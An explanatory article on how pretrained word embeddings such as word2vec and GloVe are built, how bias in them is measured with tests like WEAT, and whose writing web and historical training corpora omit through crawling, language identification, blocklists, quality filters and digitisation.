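# Pretrained word embeddings and the people their training text leaves out

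## What is a pretrained word embedding, and why do people reuse one?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A computer program derives the numbers from a large body of text by looking at which other words appear near each word, so words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. Representing a word such as *spinach* as 300 numbers lets software do arithmetic with it. The software can measure how close two words are, average the words in a sentence, or pass the result to another program that sorts headlines by subject. The technique has roots in the 1980s and spread widely after 2013, when a team at Google released word2vec, a fast program for computing embeddings.

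Many researchers and developers never run such a program. They download a pretrained embedding, a file of vectors that somebody else fitted to a large collection of text (the training corpus) and released for reuse. The alternative is local training, which means fitting an embedding to the particular texts they want to study or serve. Downloading is quicker, but the vectors reflect how words are used in the training corpus. One widely used file was fitted partly to Gigaword, an archive of English newswire. People whom the news agencies seldom covered, and whose own writing the agencies never distributed, had little influence on its vectors.

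Word2vec and its contemporaries produce static embeddings, with one fixed vector per word. Contextual embeddings, which became common with the language model BERT in 2018, give each use of a word its own vector, so the *bank* of a river and the *bank* that lends money get different vectors.

### From counts to vectors

The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." O'Connor's university lecture slides, *Word Embeddings (more)* (2025), illustrate this with ong choi, a vegetable unfamiliar to many English speakers. Someone who reads that cooks sauté ong choi with garlic, serve it over rice and salt its leaves will guess that it is a leafy green like spinach. A program can reach the same result by counting. Each number in the invented table below is a co-occurrence count, the number of times two words appear within a set distance of each other.

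| | garlic | rice | leaves | driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spinach | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| ong choi | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| taxi | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Each row is already a crude vector. *Spinach* and *ong choi* have similar profiles, although one is much more common than the other. *Taxi* overlaps with both a little because the count for *leaves* includes both the verb and the plural noun.

A real table has hundreds of thousands of rows and columns, and most of its cells hold zero. The GloVe method, from Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, squeezes it into short vectors. Their starting point was that ratios of co-occurrence are more informative than raw counts. In a corpus of 6 billion words, *solid* was 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* was only about a twelfth as likely. For *water*, which goes with both, and *fashion*, which goes with neither,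 the ratio was close to one. If the vectors reproduce the logarithms of the counts, then differences between vectors reproduce these ratios. GloVe therefore looks for the vectors that make the following sum as small as possible:

J = Σᵢⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) · (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j occurs near word i. The vector wᵢ represents word i as the word of interest, and w̃ⱼ represents word j as a neighbour. Their dot product is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The terms bᵢ and b̃ⱼ are single numbers that account for how common each word is. Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them repeatedly until the predicted logarithms are close to the real ones. The published vector for each word is the sum of its w and its w̃.

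The weight f determines how much each pair contributes. Pennington and colleagues set it to (x/100)^¾ for counts below 100 and to 1 for counts of 100 or more. A pair with a count of 1 has a weight of about 0.03, and a pair that never co-occurs drops out. They counted neighbours up to ten words away on either side, with closer ones counting for more. For most of their corpora they kept only the 400,000 most frequent words, so rarer words have no vector.

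Word2vec produces a similar result without building the table. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes its best-known variant, skip-gram with negative sampling. The program goes through the text word by word and adjusts the vectors of each word and its neighbours to raise their dot products. For each of these pairs, it also draws a few random words from the vocabulary (two to five for a large corpus, up to twenty for a small one), treats them as false neighbours, and adjusts the vectors to lower the dot products. After billions of adjustments, the vectors of words that share many neighbours have moved in much the same directions. Mikolov and colleagues discarded every word that occurred fewer than five times.

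Pennington and colleagues argue that the two methods are not very different at a basic level, since both draw on the same co-occurrence statistics. This matters for the people a corpus leaves out because both methods learn only from the text. If a sense of a word is common in speech but never appears in the corpus, it cannot affect the word's vector.

### Measuring closeness, and measuring association

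The usual measure of how close two vectors lie is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and ignores their length:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where |a|, the length of a, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. In the invented table, *spinach* is (8, 4, 8, 0), with length 12, and *ong choi* is (2, 2, 1, 0), with length 3. Their dot product is 16 + 8 + 8 = 32, so their cosine similarity is 32/36, or about 0.89. *Taxi*, with length 5, scores 0.40 against *spinach* and 0.20 against *ong choi*. Trained vectors behave in the same manner at a larger scale. The documentation of Google's *word2vec* lists the nearest neighbours of *france* in one model as *spain* (0.68), *belgium* (0.67) and *netherlands* (0.65).

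Social scientists wanted to compare whole groups of words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, gave them the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. They modelled it on a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair one concept with another. The WEAT needs two sets of target words, X and Y (say, flowers and insects), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (say, pleasant and unpleasant words). For any single word w, the lean towards A is

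s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

and the effect size for the two target sets is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

The test checks whether d could be due to chance by reshuffling the target words between X and Y many times and counting how often the shuffled gap exceeds the real one. Caliskan and colleagues found d = 1.50 for flowers against insects, 1.81 for male against female names with career and family words as the attributes, and 1.41 for European American against African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words as the attributes.

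A positive score means that the words in X lean towards A, as opposed to B, more than the words in Y do. Different patterns can produce such a score, and people often read too much into it. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) breaks down two of the original results. In the test of musical instruments against weapons (d = 1.53), instruments sit nearer the pleasant words and weapons nearer the unpleasant ones. In the test of young people's names against old people's names (d = 1.21), both sets sit nearer the pleasant words, but the young names more so. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that the test can confirm that a stereotype exists but cannot prove that none does, so a score near zero doesn't show that an embedding is unbiased.

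### The files people download

People often reuse the same fairly small number of releases. The figures below come from Google's documentation, the download page of Stanford NLP (the research group that made GloVe), and descriptions of the vectors in recent papers that use them. A token is roughly a word, and Common Crawl is a large public archive of web pages.

| Released vectors | Training text | Vocabulary |
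|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | about 100 billion words of news | 3 million words and phrases |
| GloVe 6B (2014) | Wikipedia and Gigaword, 6 billion tokens | 400,000 words |
| GloVe 42B (2014) | Common Crawl, 42 billion tokens | 1.9 million words |
| GloVe 840B (2014) | Common Crawl, 840 billion tokens | 2.2 million words |
| GloVe Twitter (2014) | 2 billion tweets, 27 billion tokens | 1.2 million words |
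| fastText wiki-news | Wikipedia and news | 1 million words |
| HistWords, English | Google Books, 1800 to 2000 | a separate set for each decade |

Unlike the others, fastText uses a word's spelling. It breaks *where* into overlapping fragments such as *whe*, *her* and *ere*, learns a vector for each fragment, and adds them up. It can therefore produce a vector for a word that never appeared in the corpus, although that vector is a guess based on the word's letters rather than its use. Its developers also offer pretrained embeddings for 157 languages.

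HistWords, which William Hamilton, Jure Leskovec and Dan Jurafsky released in 2016, lets historians follow a word from decade to decade, but some words lack usable vectors in some decades. When Wolfe and colleagues used it to test how mathematics and the arts are associated with gender, they had to replace *math*, *calculus* and *symphony* because those words had all-zero vectors in several decades. The test compares words by the angle between their vectors, which is undefined when one vector is all zeros.

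The training programs are free, but people reuse pretrained embeddings because training their own also takes computing time and a lot of text. The text is harder to get. On the 32-core machine that Pennington and colleagues used in 2014, processing the 6-billion-token corpus and fitting 300-number vectors to it took about a day. Embeddings improve with more text. On a test of analogies between phrases, Mikolov and colleagues reached 72 percent accuracy with 33 billion words and 66 percent with 6 billion. Hardly anyone who studies a small town's newspaper or a patients' forum has a billion words of text from it.

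Caliskan and colleagues gave other reasons for using Stanford's vectors instead of training their own. Nobody could suspect them of tuning the embedding to get the result, other researchers could repeat the work exactly, and the findings would be relevant to existing software that used the same files. These good reasons have helped keep the 2014 files in use long after their text became outdated. The 2014 Wikipedia and Gigaword set, for example, has no vector for *covid*. In *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025), which introduces updated vectors, the Stanford group concedes that nobody carefully documented the exact data and preprocessing behind the originals.

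### Who still uses static embeddings

Static word vectors are still used in late 2026 where speed or transparency matters more than peak accuracy, although contextual models took over most language processing years ago.

Engineers reuse static embeddings because they are fast. A static embedding needs only a table lookup, whereas a contextual model has to run a neural network over every sentence. *SwiftEmbed* (2025) uses static lookup because contextual models cannot respond within five milliseconds under heavy load without special hardware. *StaRSE* (2026), a compact system for Russian sentences, also cites memory use and hardware cost. Several newer static models get their vectors from larger models. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) describes two of them, WordLlama, which takes its word vectors from the input layer of large language models such as Llama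 3, and Model2Vec, which runs single words through a contextual model and stores the output. A developer who picks one of these avoids the 2014 training text but inherits the text used to train the larger model.

Static embeddings appeal to psychologists and social scientists mainly because they are transparent. In *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, Plisiecki (2026) calls them an unusually good default for the scientific analysis of meaning, because a researcher can average a list of words, draw a line from *poor* to *rich*, and check the result by looking at the nearest neighbours. Contextual vectors mix meaning with punctuation, capital letters and word position, and it is often unclear which layer of the network to measure. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) finds that static vectors make it comparatively easy to track a word's predominant use over time, but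 handle words with many senses poorly. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) used word2vec to study local English in New Zealand, partly because adapting a model like BERT to that variety would have taken too much computing.

*Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (Matsui and Ferrara, 2022) found that researchers in most of the surveyed studies trained embeddings on their own texts, such as job advertisements or documents about central banks. Pretrained models were also popular, mainly for broad questions about culture and bias, or about how people perceive risk and leadership.

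Researchers also use static vectors as a baseline for judging large language models. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) examined claims that such models contain an internal map of the world by rerunning the analysis with GloVe, word2vec and fastText. These vectors alone accounted for 50 to 59 percent of the variation in the coordinates of about 39,000 places. The language models did considerably better, but word associations alone evidently contain a good deal of geographic information.

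*Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) uses GloVe 6B to study how topics cluster within long texts. It uses static vectors because keeping each word's vector the same makes it possible to shuffle a text and see exactly what changes. The analysis skips words that have no vector, so gaps in GloVe's vocabulary carry over into the results. In the four texts examined most closely, the skipped words make up under 2 percent of the total, which is probably harmless for that study. But they are mainly proper nouns, archaic forms and dialect words, and a study of dialect speakers could lose most of its subject by skipping them.

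### Input to a system, or evidence about a society

These examples fall into two kinds of use, and a gap in the corpus does different damage in each.

An embedding can be an input to another system. O'Connor's slides describe the simplest method, which is to average the vectors of all the words in a document and give the average to a classifier. For short texts, this often works better than counting words. Developers call the classifier's job a downstream task. A developer can test how well the system does this task by trying it on labelled examples, including examples from the people most likely to get poor service, but may not do so.

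Researchers can also use an embedding as evidence about a society. A researcher measures how close *immigrant* lies to *crime* and reports the result as a fact about the culture that produced the text. There is usually no known correct answer to check the result against. If the corpus contained only part of that culture, the number looks just as precise, and the error becomes a false statement about people. Vectors can work well as inputs to a predictive model and still be poor tools for measurement, a difference in standards that Plisiecki calls the "prediction-measurement gap."

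Results from one use also transfer poorly to the other. Wolfe and colleagues review several studies of this, including one in which Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and co-authors found that WEAT scores did not correlate with bias in applications such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. A WEAT score is therefore weak evidence of whether a product built on the same vectors will treat people fairly.

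### Four faults that look alike

The term "biased data" covers at least four different situations, though critics of pretrained embeddings tend to use it to explain every troubling result. To tell the situations apart, imagine a corpus drawn from one country's newspapers and websites, and a community on an offshore island, Orrin, with its own surnames and words.

Omission means that the corpus contains little or no writing by a group, or little or no mention of it. The islanders call a shared fishing boat a *tarrick*. They use the word every day and print it in a newsletter, but nobody has put the newsletter online, so the word never enters the corpus and has no vector. It is therefore an out-of-vocabulary word. Software that processes an islander's complaint about a damaged tarrick drops the word for what was damaged.

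A scarce word appears in the training text, but too rarely to establish its meaning. Suppose *tarrick* appears on nine web pages, six of them about the same shipwreck. Its vector is then close to those of *drowned* and *coastguard*, but it would have been somewhere else if the word had appeared on nine different pages.

A word's vector can be distorted even when the word appears often in the training text. The island name *Orrin* appears 50,000 times, almost always in mainland reports of smuggling trials. Its vector is stable, and another 50,000 such reports would produce the same one. But the vector reflects how mainland court reporters write about the island, so a researcher would be wrong to treat it as a description of island life.

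In the last situation, the vectors accurately record a prejudice. Suppose the corpus includes a fair proportion of islanders' own writing, but mainland landlords despise tenants with Orrin surnames and write accordingly. The vectors then place those surnames near unpleasant words. This correctly reflects how the landlords write, and a historian of housing would want to know it. If software used the same vectors to rank rental applications, they could help to turn islanders away.

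These problems need different remedies. More text of the same kind will fix scarcity but not distortion. Adding the islanders' newsletter helps with omission and distortion, but it will not remove contempt that mainlanders do express. Showing that an association is a faithful recording requires evidence from outside the corpus. Caliskan and colleagues had such evidence for a related question. Across 50 occupations, the association of the job title with female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of American workers in that job who were women. Most associations that people measure have no comparable official statistic.

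*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) notes that a WEAT score depends only on the vectors of the words in the four lists, so scarcity, distortion and an accurately recorded prejudice can all produce the same d. Omission may not affect the score at all. When Caliskan and colleagues tested African American names, some names from the original psychological experiment were too rare to include, even in a corpus of 840 billion tokens. They dropped those names, along with an equal number of randomly chosen European American names to keep the lists the same length, so their score of 1.41 covers only the names that remained.

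## Whose writing is missing from web-scale training text?

Caliskan and colleagues could not test some African American names because they were too rare, even in 840 billion tokens of web text. A corpus of that size still leaves people out at several stages. Some people write little online, and a crawler, the program that collects web pages, cannot reach everything that others write. The people who assemble the corpus then discard pages that software does not recognise as English, that contain a banned word, or that score badly on an automatic quality test.

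Researchers have studied these losses mainly in corpora for training large language models, and none of the audits described here examined a word embedding. Their findings matter for embeddings because both kinds of model learn from the same text. Carlson and colleagues trained one of their two sets of 2024 GloVe vectors on about 220 billion tokens from Dolma, an open corpus built for language models. About 60 billion of those tokens came from C4, a filtered web corpus that Google engineers made from a single month of Common Crawl. The 2014 vectors may well have similar gaps, but their training text is too poorly documented to check.

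### Who writes online, and what a crawler reaches

Developers have long trained language models on a few sources that they take to be good writing: Wikipedia, books, news, and web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) gathered evidence on who writes them. Wikipedia had still not closed the gender gap among its editors, and rural areas had fewer editors and thinner coverage. Of the ten people whom English Wikipedia mentioned most often, seven were US presidents and the only woman was Queen Victoria. In 2016, 71 percent of Reddit's users were male. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37 percent of the US population but 17 percent of newsroom staff. These figures are old, but much of the training text is too; *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 92 percent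 of C4 dates from 2011 to 2019. GloVe's Twitter vectors have a similar weakness because, as *Language, Place, and Social Media* notes, Twitter's users do not match the populations of the places where they live.

Common Crawl adds three to five billion web pages a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), but it omits pages that require a login. This excludes much of social media, where many people do most of their informal writing. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that English accounts for 42 percent of a late-2025 Common Crawl release and Russian, the second most common language, for about 6 percent.

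Coverage is uneven even among English speakers. Dodge and colleagues looked up the server locations of 175,000 randomly chosen C4 pages and found just over half in the United States. For every 10,000 pages hosted in the United States, there were about 340 in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers.

Server location is a poor guide to an author's country, because many site owners host their sites abroad. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) uses a better one, the "about me" or "about us" pages of 10.3 million websites from 24 Common Crawl snapshots. The researchers used software to extract each owner's topic, country and, for individuals, occupation. India came third, behind the United States and Britain, so the server count had probably understated India's share. Pakistan, Nigeria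 and the Philippines were still not in the top ten.

The mix of websites in a corpus also affects how often a group's name appears near positive or negative words. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in the C4 paragraphs that mention *Jewish* or *Arab*. The positive share was 73.2 percent for *Jewish* and 65.7 percent for *Arab*, a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in C4's New York Times articles, and there was no gap in its Al Jazeera articles.

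### English that software does not recognise

C4 includes only pages that a program called langdetect rated at least 99 percent likely to be English. Lucy and colleagues tested langdetect and three similar programs on one page from each website in their dataset, discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, or somewhat fewer where many scores tied. All four tended to give low scores to pages from Asia. One of them, CLD2, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe.

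Part of that gap comes from subject matter, since 29 percent of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a low-scoring group about equipment and its quality. But Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent when Lucy and colleagues held topic and page length constant. One reason is that the programs misclassified English as another language when it contained many foreign names of people, products or places. Another is that some pages were bilingual, with an English text beside its Chinese or Polish version, and the programs scored the page as a whole. A country's GDP had no significant relationship with its scores.

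These results probably understate the loss, because Lucy and colleagues began with pages that fastText's language identifier, one of the four programs, had already scored above 0.5 for English. The worst-affected pages had therefore already been removed. For word embeddings, one clear loss is names. The programs tend to mislabel pages of English prose full of Vietnamese surnames, and a surname that disappears from the corpus cannot appear in a WEAT. Minority dialects are also affected, because language identification is unreliable for them, according to a recent review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

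### One listed word removes the page

After identifying English text, C4's makers deleted lines that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark, and pages with fewer than five sentences. Together with other cleaning, this cut the corpus from 1.4 trillion tokens to 198 billion. Dodge and colleagues did not measure whose writing these rules removed, but someone who never ends a line with punctuation would lose every line.

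They did audit the next step, a blocklist. The list contains over 400 words, according to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, and was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. C4's makers discarded any page that contained even one listed word. This removed 8 percent of the remaining pages but 21 percent of the tokens, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

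Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care. The researchers also searched for 22 kinds of identity terms and found that mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed, ahead of racial and ethnic terms. In a sample of 50 discarded pages that mentioned *lesbian* or *gay*, 22 percent of the *lesbian* pages and 36 percent of the *gay* pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of the discarded pages were about same-sex relationships, including marriage.

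The most widely repeated result concerns dialect. Dodge and colleagues used a classifier, trained on 60 million tweets, to estimate from a page's wording whether it resembles the English of Black, Hispanic or white Americans. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the pages labelled as African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use, compared with 32 percent of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2 percent of those labelled as white-aligned English. These rates are only as reliable as the classifier's labels. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to check the same classifier's output on C4, and the speakers rejected more than half of its African American Language labels. The 42 percent is therefore the removal rate for pages that the classifier judged similar to the dialect, some of which were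 junk.

C4 leaves out any page that contains a word on its blocklist. *Sex* is on the list, so an embedding trained only on C4 would have no vector for it. The blocklist also changes the vectors of words that are not on it. For example, the embedding would learn *lesbian* only from pages with none of the listed words, so pornography and much sexual-health advice would not contribute to its vector.

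### What a quality filter keeps

A quality filter is an automatic rule or classifier that discards web pages judged unfit for training. The developers of GPT-3 trained theirs to separate random web pages from Wikipedia, books and pages linked in popular Reddit posts, then favoured pages that resembled the second group. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They chose school papers because they could match a school's postcode to census data, whereas most web pages carry no information about their authors.

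Papers from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but the individual effects were modest. The average quality score was one percentage point higher with a doubling of local house prices, or with an extra 17 points in the share of adults with a degree. Papers from entirely urban counties scored about seven points higher than those from entirely rural ones. All the social factors together explained 14 percent of the variation between schools. Subject matter had much larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than those about food, while opinion pieces that used *I*, *we* or *you* scored about five points lower than those that didn't.

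The quality scores also had little to do with other ideas of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. Among 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the exam question predicted the quality score far better than the examiner's mark did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama scored below fan fiction.

Lucy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing six quality filters on a far broader set of authors. Discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of pages under a GPT-3-style filter removed 33 percent of home inspectors' pages and 24 percent of estate agents'. Keeping only the top tenth preserved 38 percent of news correspondents' pages and 37 percent of game developers'. A filter modelled on Wikipedia removed about a fifth of the pages by women who introduced themselves as *momma* or *mama*. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations fared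 slightly better overall.

Some results suggest that quality filters don't simply favour the powerful. Lucy and colleagues expected organisations, which have professional editors, to score better than individuals, but they scored worse. One set of rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 28.3 percent of organisations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals' pages. This evidence suggests that quality filters select mostly for subject and genre. They disadvantage people whose work, or way of writing about it, falls outside the genres that the filters' designers used as models.

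### How much African American Language is left

Deas and colleagues carried out the most detailed audit of a single community's language. They ran the tweet-trained classifier on 12 open corpora, sampling the largest ones, and counted the documents for which African American Language was the most likely label.

| Corpus | Share of documents labelled African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
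| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational pages only) | 0.0009% |

These shares count documents in a dialect, not documents by Black authors, many of whom write online in mainstream English. Even so, they are very low. The blocklist made the dialect scarcer, but most of the scarcity was there without it. About one document in 900 carries the label in the version of C4 made without the blocklist, and about one in 1,300 in the version made with it.

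The real shares may be lower still. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics or language processing judged 1,054 of the C4 texts. They found features of African American Language in 45 percent of the texts to which the classifier had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 percent of those to which it had given more than 0.9. Many of the rejected documents were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which share some of the dialect's vocabulary but contain no sentences. If the annotators' judgments held for all the labelled documents, C4's share would be about 0.03 percent. The exact figure is unknown, because the classifier could also miss documents that are only partly in the dialect.

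The annotators also thought that 51 percent of the C4 texts that did have features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written. Others came from companies that imitated the style on social media, or from forum users who exaggerated it. At least 12 percent of the documents the classifier had labelled shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but differ from everyday speech.

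This makes an embedding distorted as well as incomplete. A word such as *finna* ("about to") might be frequent enough to get a vector, but its nearest neighbours might largely reflect its use in lyrics, advertising and imitation. The annotators also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but that figure deserves less weight because they agreed with one another no more often than expected by chance.

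Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters, including language identifiers, toxicity classifiers, quality classifiers and language models prompted to rate text. They compared equal numbers of African American and white mainstream texts from RedPajama-v2, using only documents that the dialect classifier had labelled with a probability of at least 0.8. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American texts lower scores on average, which makes those texts more likely to be thrown out.

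This comparison has two weaknesses. It uses texts with a probability above 0.8, the range in which the annotators rejected most of the C4 labels, so the filters may have been correctly marking down keyword lists. The white mainstream texts were also about 50% longer, and Gururangan and colleagues had found that longer texts score higher. The result fits what other researchers have found about toxicity classifiers and Black speech, but it doesn't establish how much the filters penalize genuine writing.

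A second experiment used texts of known origin: transcribed conversations with African American speakers, tweets, and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations above the other two, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The experiment included no matching texts from white speakers, so it cannot show whether the filters treat the two groups equally. But it suggests that many filters would let natural Black speech through if the web contained more of it. Transcripts like these are rare online, and Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

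### Whose names disappear

Filters can also remove mentions of a community, which affects what an embedding holds about its members even if they wrote none of the text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) measured this loss for seven filters. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and matched the names in them to 10.8 million people in Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. Each sample had about 128,000 matched mentions, and the table gives the percentage that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

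| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
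| Quality, modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters meant to remove harmful text always affect women most. The numbers mostly support this, although the differences under Perspective API are trivial, and the HateBase list removed more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women. The two quality filters removed far more text and affected men more than women.

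Women made up 21.5 percent of the mentions before any filtering. C4's word list lowers that share to 21.2 percent, while the OpenWebText quality filter raises it to 24.7 percent. The harm filters have very little effect compared with the initial imbalance. The starting figure needs careful interpretation because Wikidata lists more men than women and more Westerners than others, and contains mainly people notable enough for an entry.

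Among Western women, the most common occupation in the removed sentences was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. Among post-colonial women, the occupation of model was over-represented in the removed sentences. A developer who does not want women's names to lie close to sexual vocabulary would probably welcome some of this removal. Which sentences are removed also depends on the tool, since profanity-check flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged.

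Outsiders can do this kind of analysis only when developers disclose their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent reports usually disclose little. Outsiders cannot audit the training corpus of Llama 3, for example. Any gaps in it carry over to static embeddings such as WordLlama.

### What filtering is for

Unfiltered web text would be a poor basis for an embedding. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that only 58 percent of Common Crawl's 194.9 billion page captures yielded at least 500 characters of clean text. Much of the rest of the web is code, pornography and boilerplate. Repetition is a particular problem for methods that count co-occurrences, because a privacy notice copied to a million sites adds a million co-occurrences for each pair of neighbouring words in it.

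Machine-made text also gets past C4's filters. The largest single source in C4 is Google's patent site, where more than a tenth of the patents come from offices that require a language other than English, so the English versions of those patents are probably machine translations. The keyword lists mistaken for African American Language are another example. Better spam removal would lower the dialect's measured share of C4, but more of the text counted as the dialect would be authentic.

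Removing abusive text is the other main reason to filter. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit material in Common Crawl, even after filtering. C4's blocklist helped somewhat, since Deas and colleagues' annotators found inappropriate and stereotyped texts more often among the pages it removed. There can also be good reasons to leave people's writing out. Lucy and colleagues point out that some authors do not want developers to train on their work, and Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more of a community's language without its consent may put its privacy at risk.

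The evidence for removing spam and abuse is much stronger than the evidence for the tools commonly used to do it. Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists at all, because whether a word is offensive depends on who is using it and why. Quality filters are not a substitute for blocklists. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, two such filters were more likely to keep a sentence that harm filters had flagged than an average sentence. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept 85 percent of all sentences and about 90 percent of flagged ones, and the one modelled on OpenWebText kept 55 and 69 percent.

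## Whose writing is missing from historical training text?

C4's makers could still recover many of the web pages their blocklist removed, but historians can rarely recover missing text. Most people alive in 1800 left no writing. The words of the rest reached today's corpora only if somebody published them, a library kept them, an institution paid to scan them and software could read the scans. Researchers have nevertheless used embeddings trained on old text to measure how past societies regarded women and minorities.

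### How old writing gets lost

The losses began with education, as most eighteenth-century women had no formal schooling and no university admitted them, according to the Women's Print History Project. The women who wrote philosophy came mostly from upper-middle-class families. Libraries and archives then kept only part of what people wrote. Zaagsma (2022), in *Digital History and the Politics of Digitization*, points out that digitisation adds a second selection to the one that archives had made. Few compilers of large collections explain their choices. Evalyn (2020), in *Women’s Writing in the Eighteenth Century Evaluating ‘Representative’ Corpora*, went through the holdings of six standard corpora for 1789 to 1799 by hand to find out whether they under-represent women.

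Historians have measured these losses most closely for the British press. Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) introduced the Environmental Scan in *Bias and representativeness in digitized newspaper collections*. It compares a digitised collection with what publishers printed, and they first tried it on a popular, publicly funded set of nineteenth-century provincial papers. Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) then applied it to the British Newspaper Archive in *Whose news?*, using trade directories from the period that listed each paper's politics, price and place of publication. The archive holds about 150 billion words but covers less than a fifth of the newspapers in the British Library. Early digitisation projects favoured openly Liberal and Conservative papers over neutral and independent ones, and later projects shifted the balance.

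Scanning the remaining newspapers would not fill every gap. Most Victorians were working class, but only a few papers specifically addressed working-class readers. So few Radical papers existed that a digital sample with none could still look representative of the press. The directories also omitted several suffragette publications.

Scanning also introduces errors. Google's first public Books data set, from 2009, covered 5 million of the 15 million books that Google had digitised, chosen partly for how well software could read their pages. Even so, *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) reports that the software often misread the long s in books from the early 1800s. This letter resembles an f, so *same* became *fame* and *said* became *faid*. In an embedding trained on such text, the vector for *fame* would partly reflect uses of *same*. Software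 can correct many of these errors, but *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (Borenstein, 2024) warns that standardising unusual language can also erase the way a particular group wrote.

### A century of stereotypes

In the best-known historical study of this kind, *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) used nine sets of HistWords vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. They describe the training text as a genre-balanced mix of Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English.

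They averaged the vectors of the words for each group, such as *she* and *her* for women or 20 surnames for Asian Americans. They then compared how far a job title or adjective, w, lay from two of these averages:

bias(w) = |w − v_men| − |w − v_women|

A positive value means that w lies closer to the words for women.

The results for jobs matched the census well. In every decade, the more women worked in an occupation, the closer its title tended to lie to the words for women. The relationship was also steady over time, so a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce about 12 percent female, whichever decade the vectors came from.

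Garg and colleagues then found that *hysterical* was one of the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but was outside the top hundred by 1990. The words most associated with Asian surnames, relative to white surnames, included *barbaric*, *monstrous* and *cruel* in 1910, and *inhibited*, *passive* and *sensitive* in 1990. The adjectives associated with women changed most sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, which the researchers connect with the women's movement.

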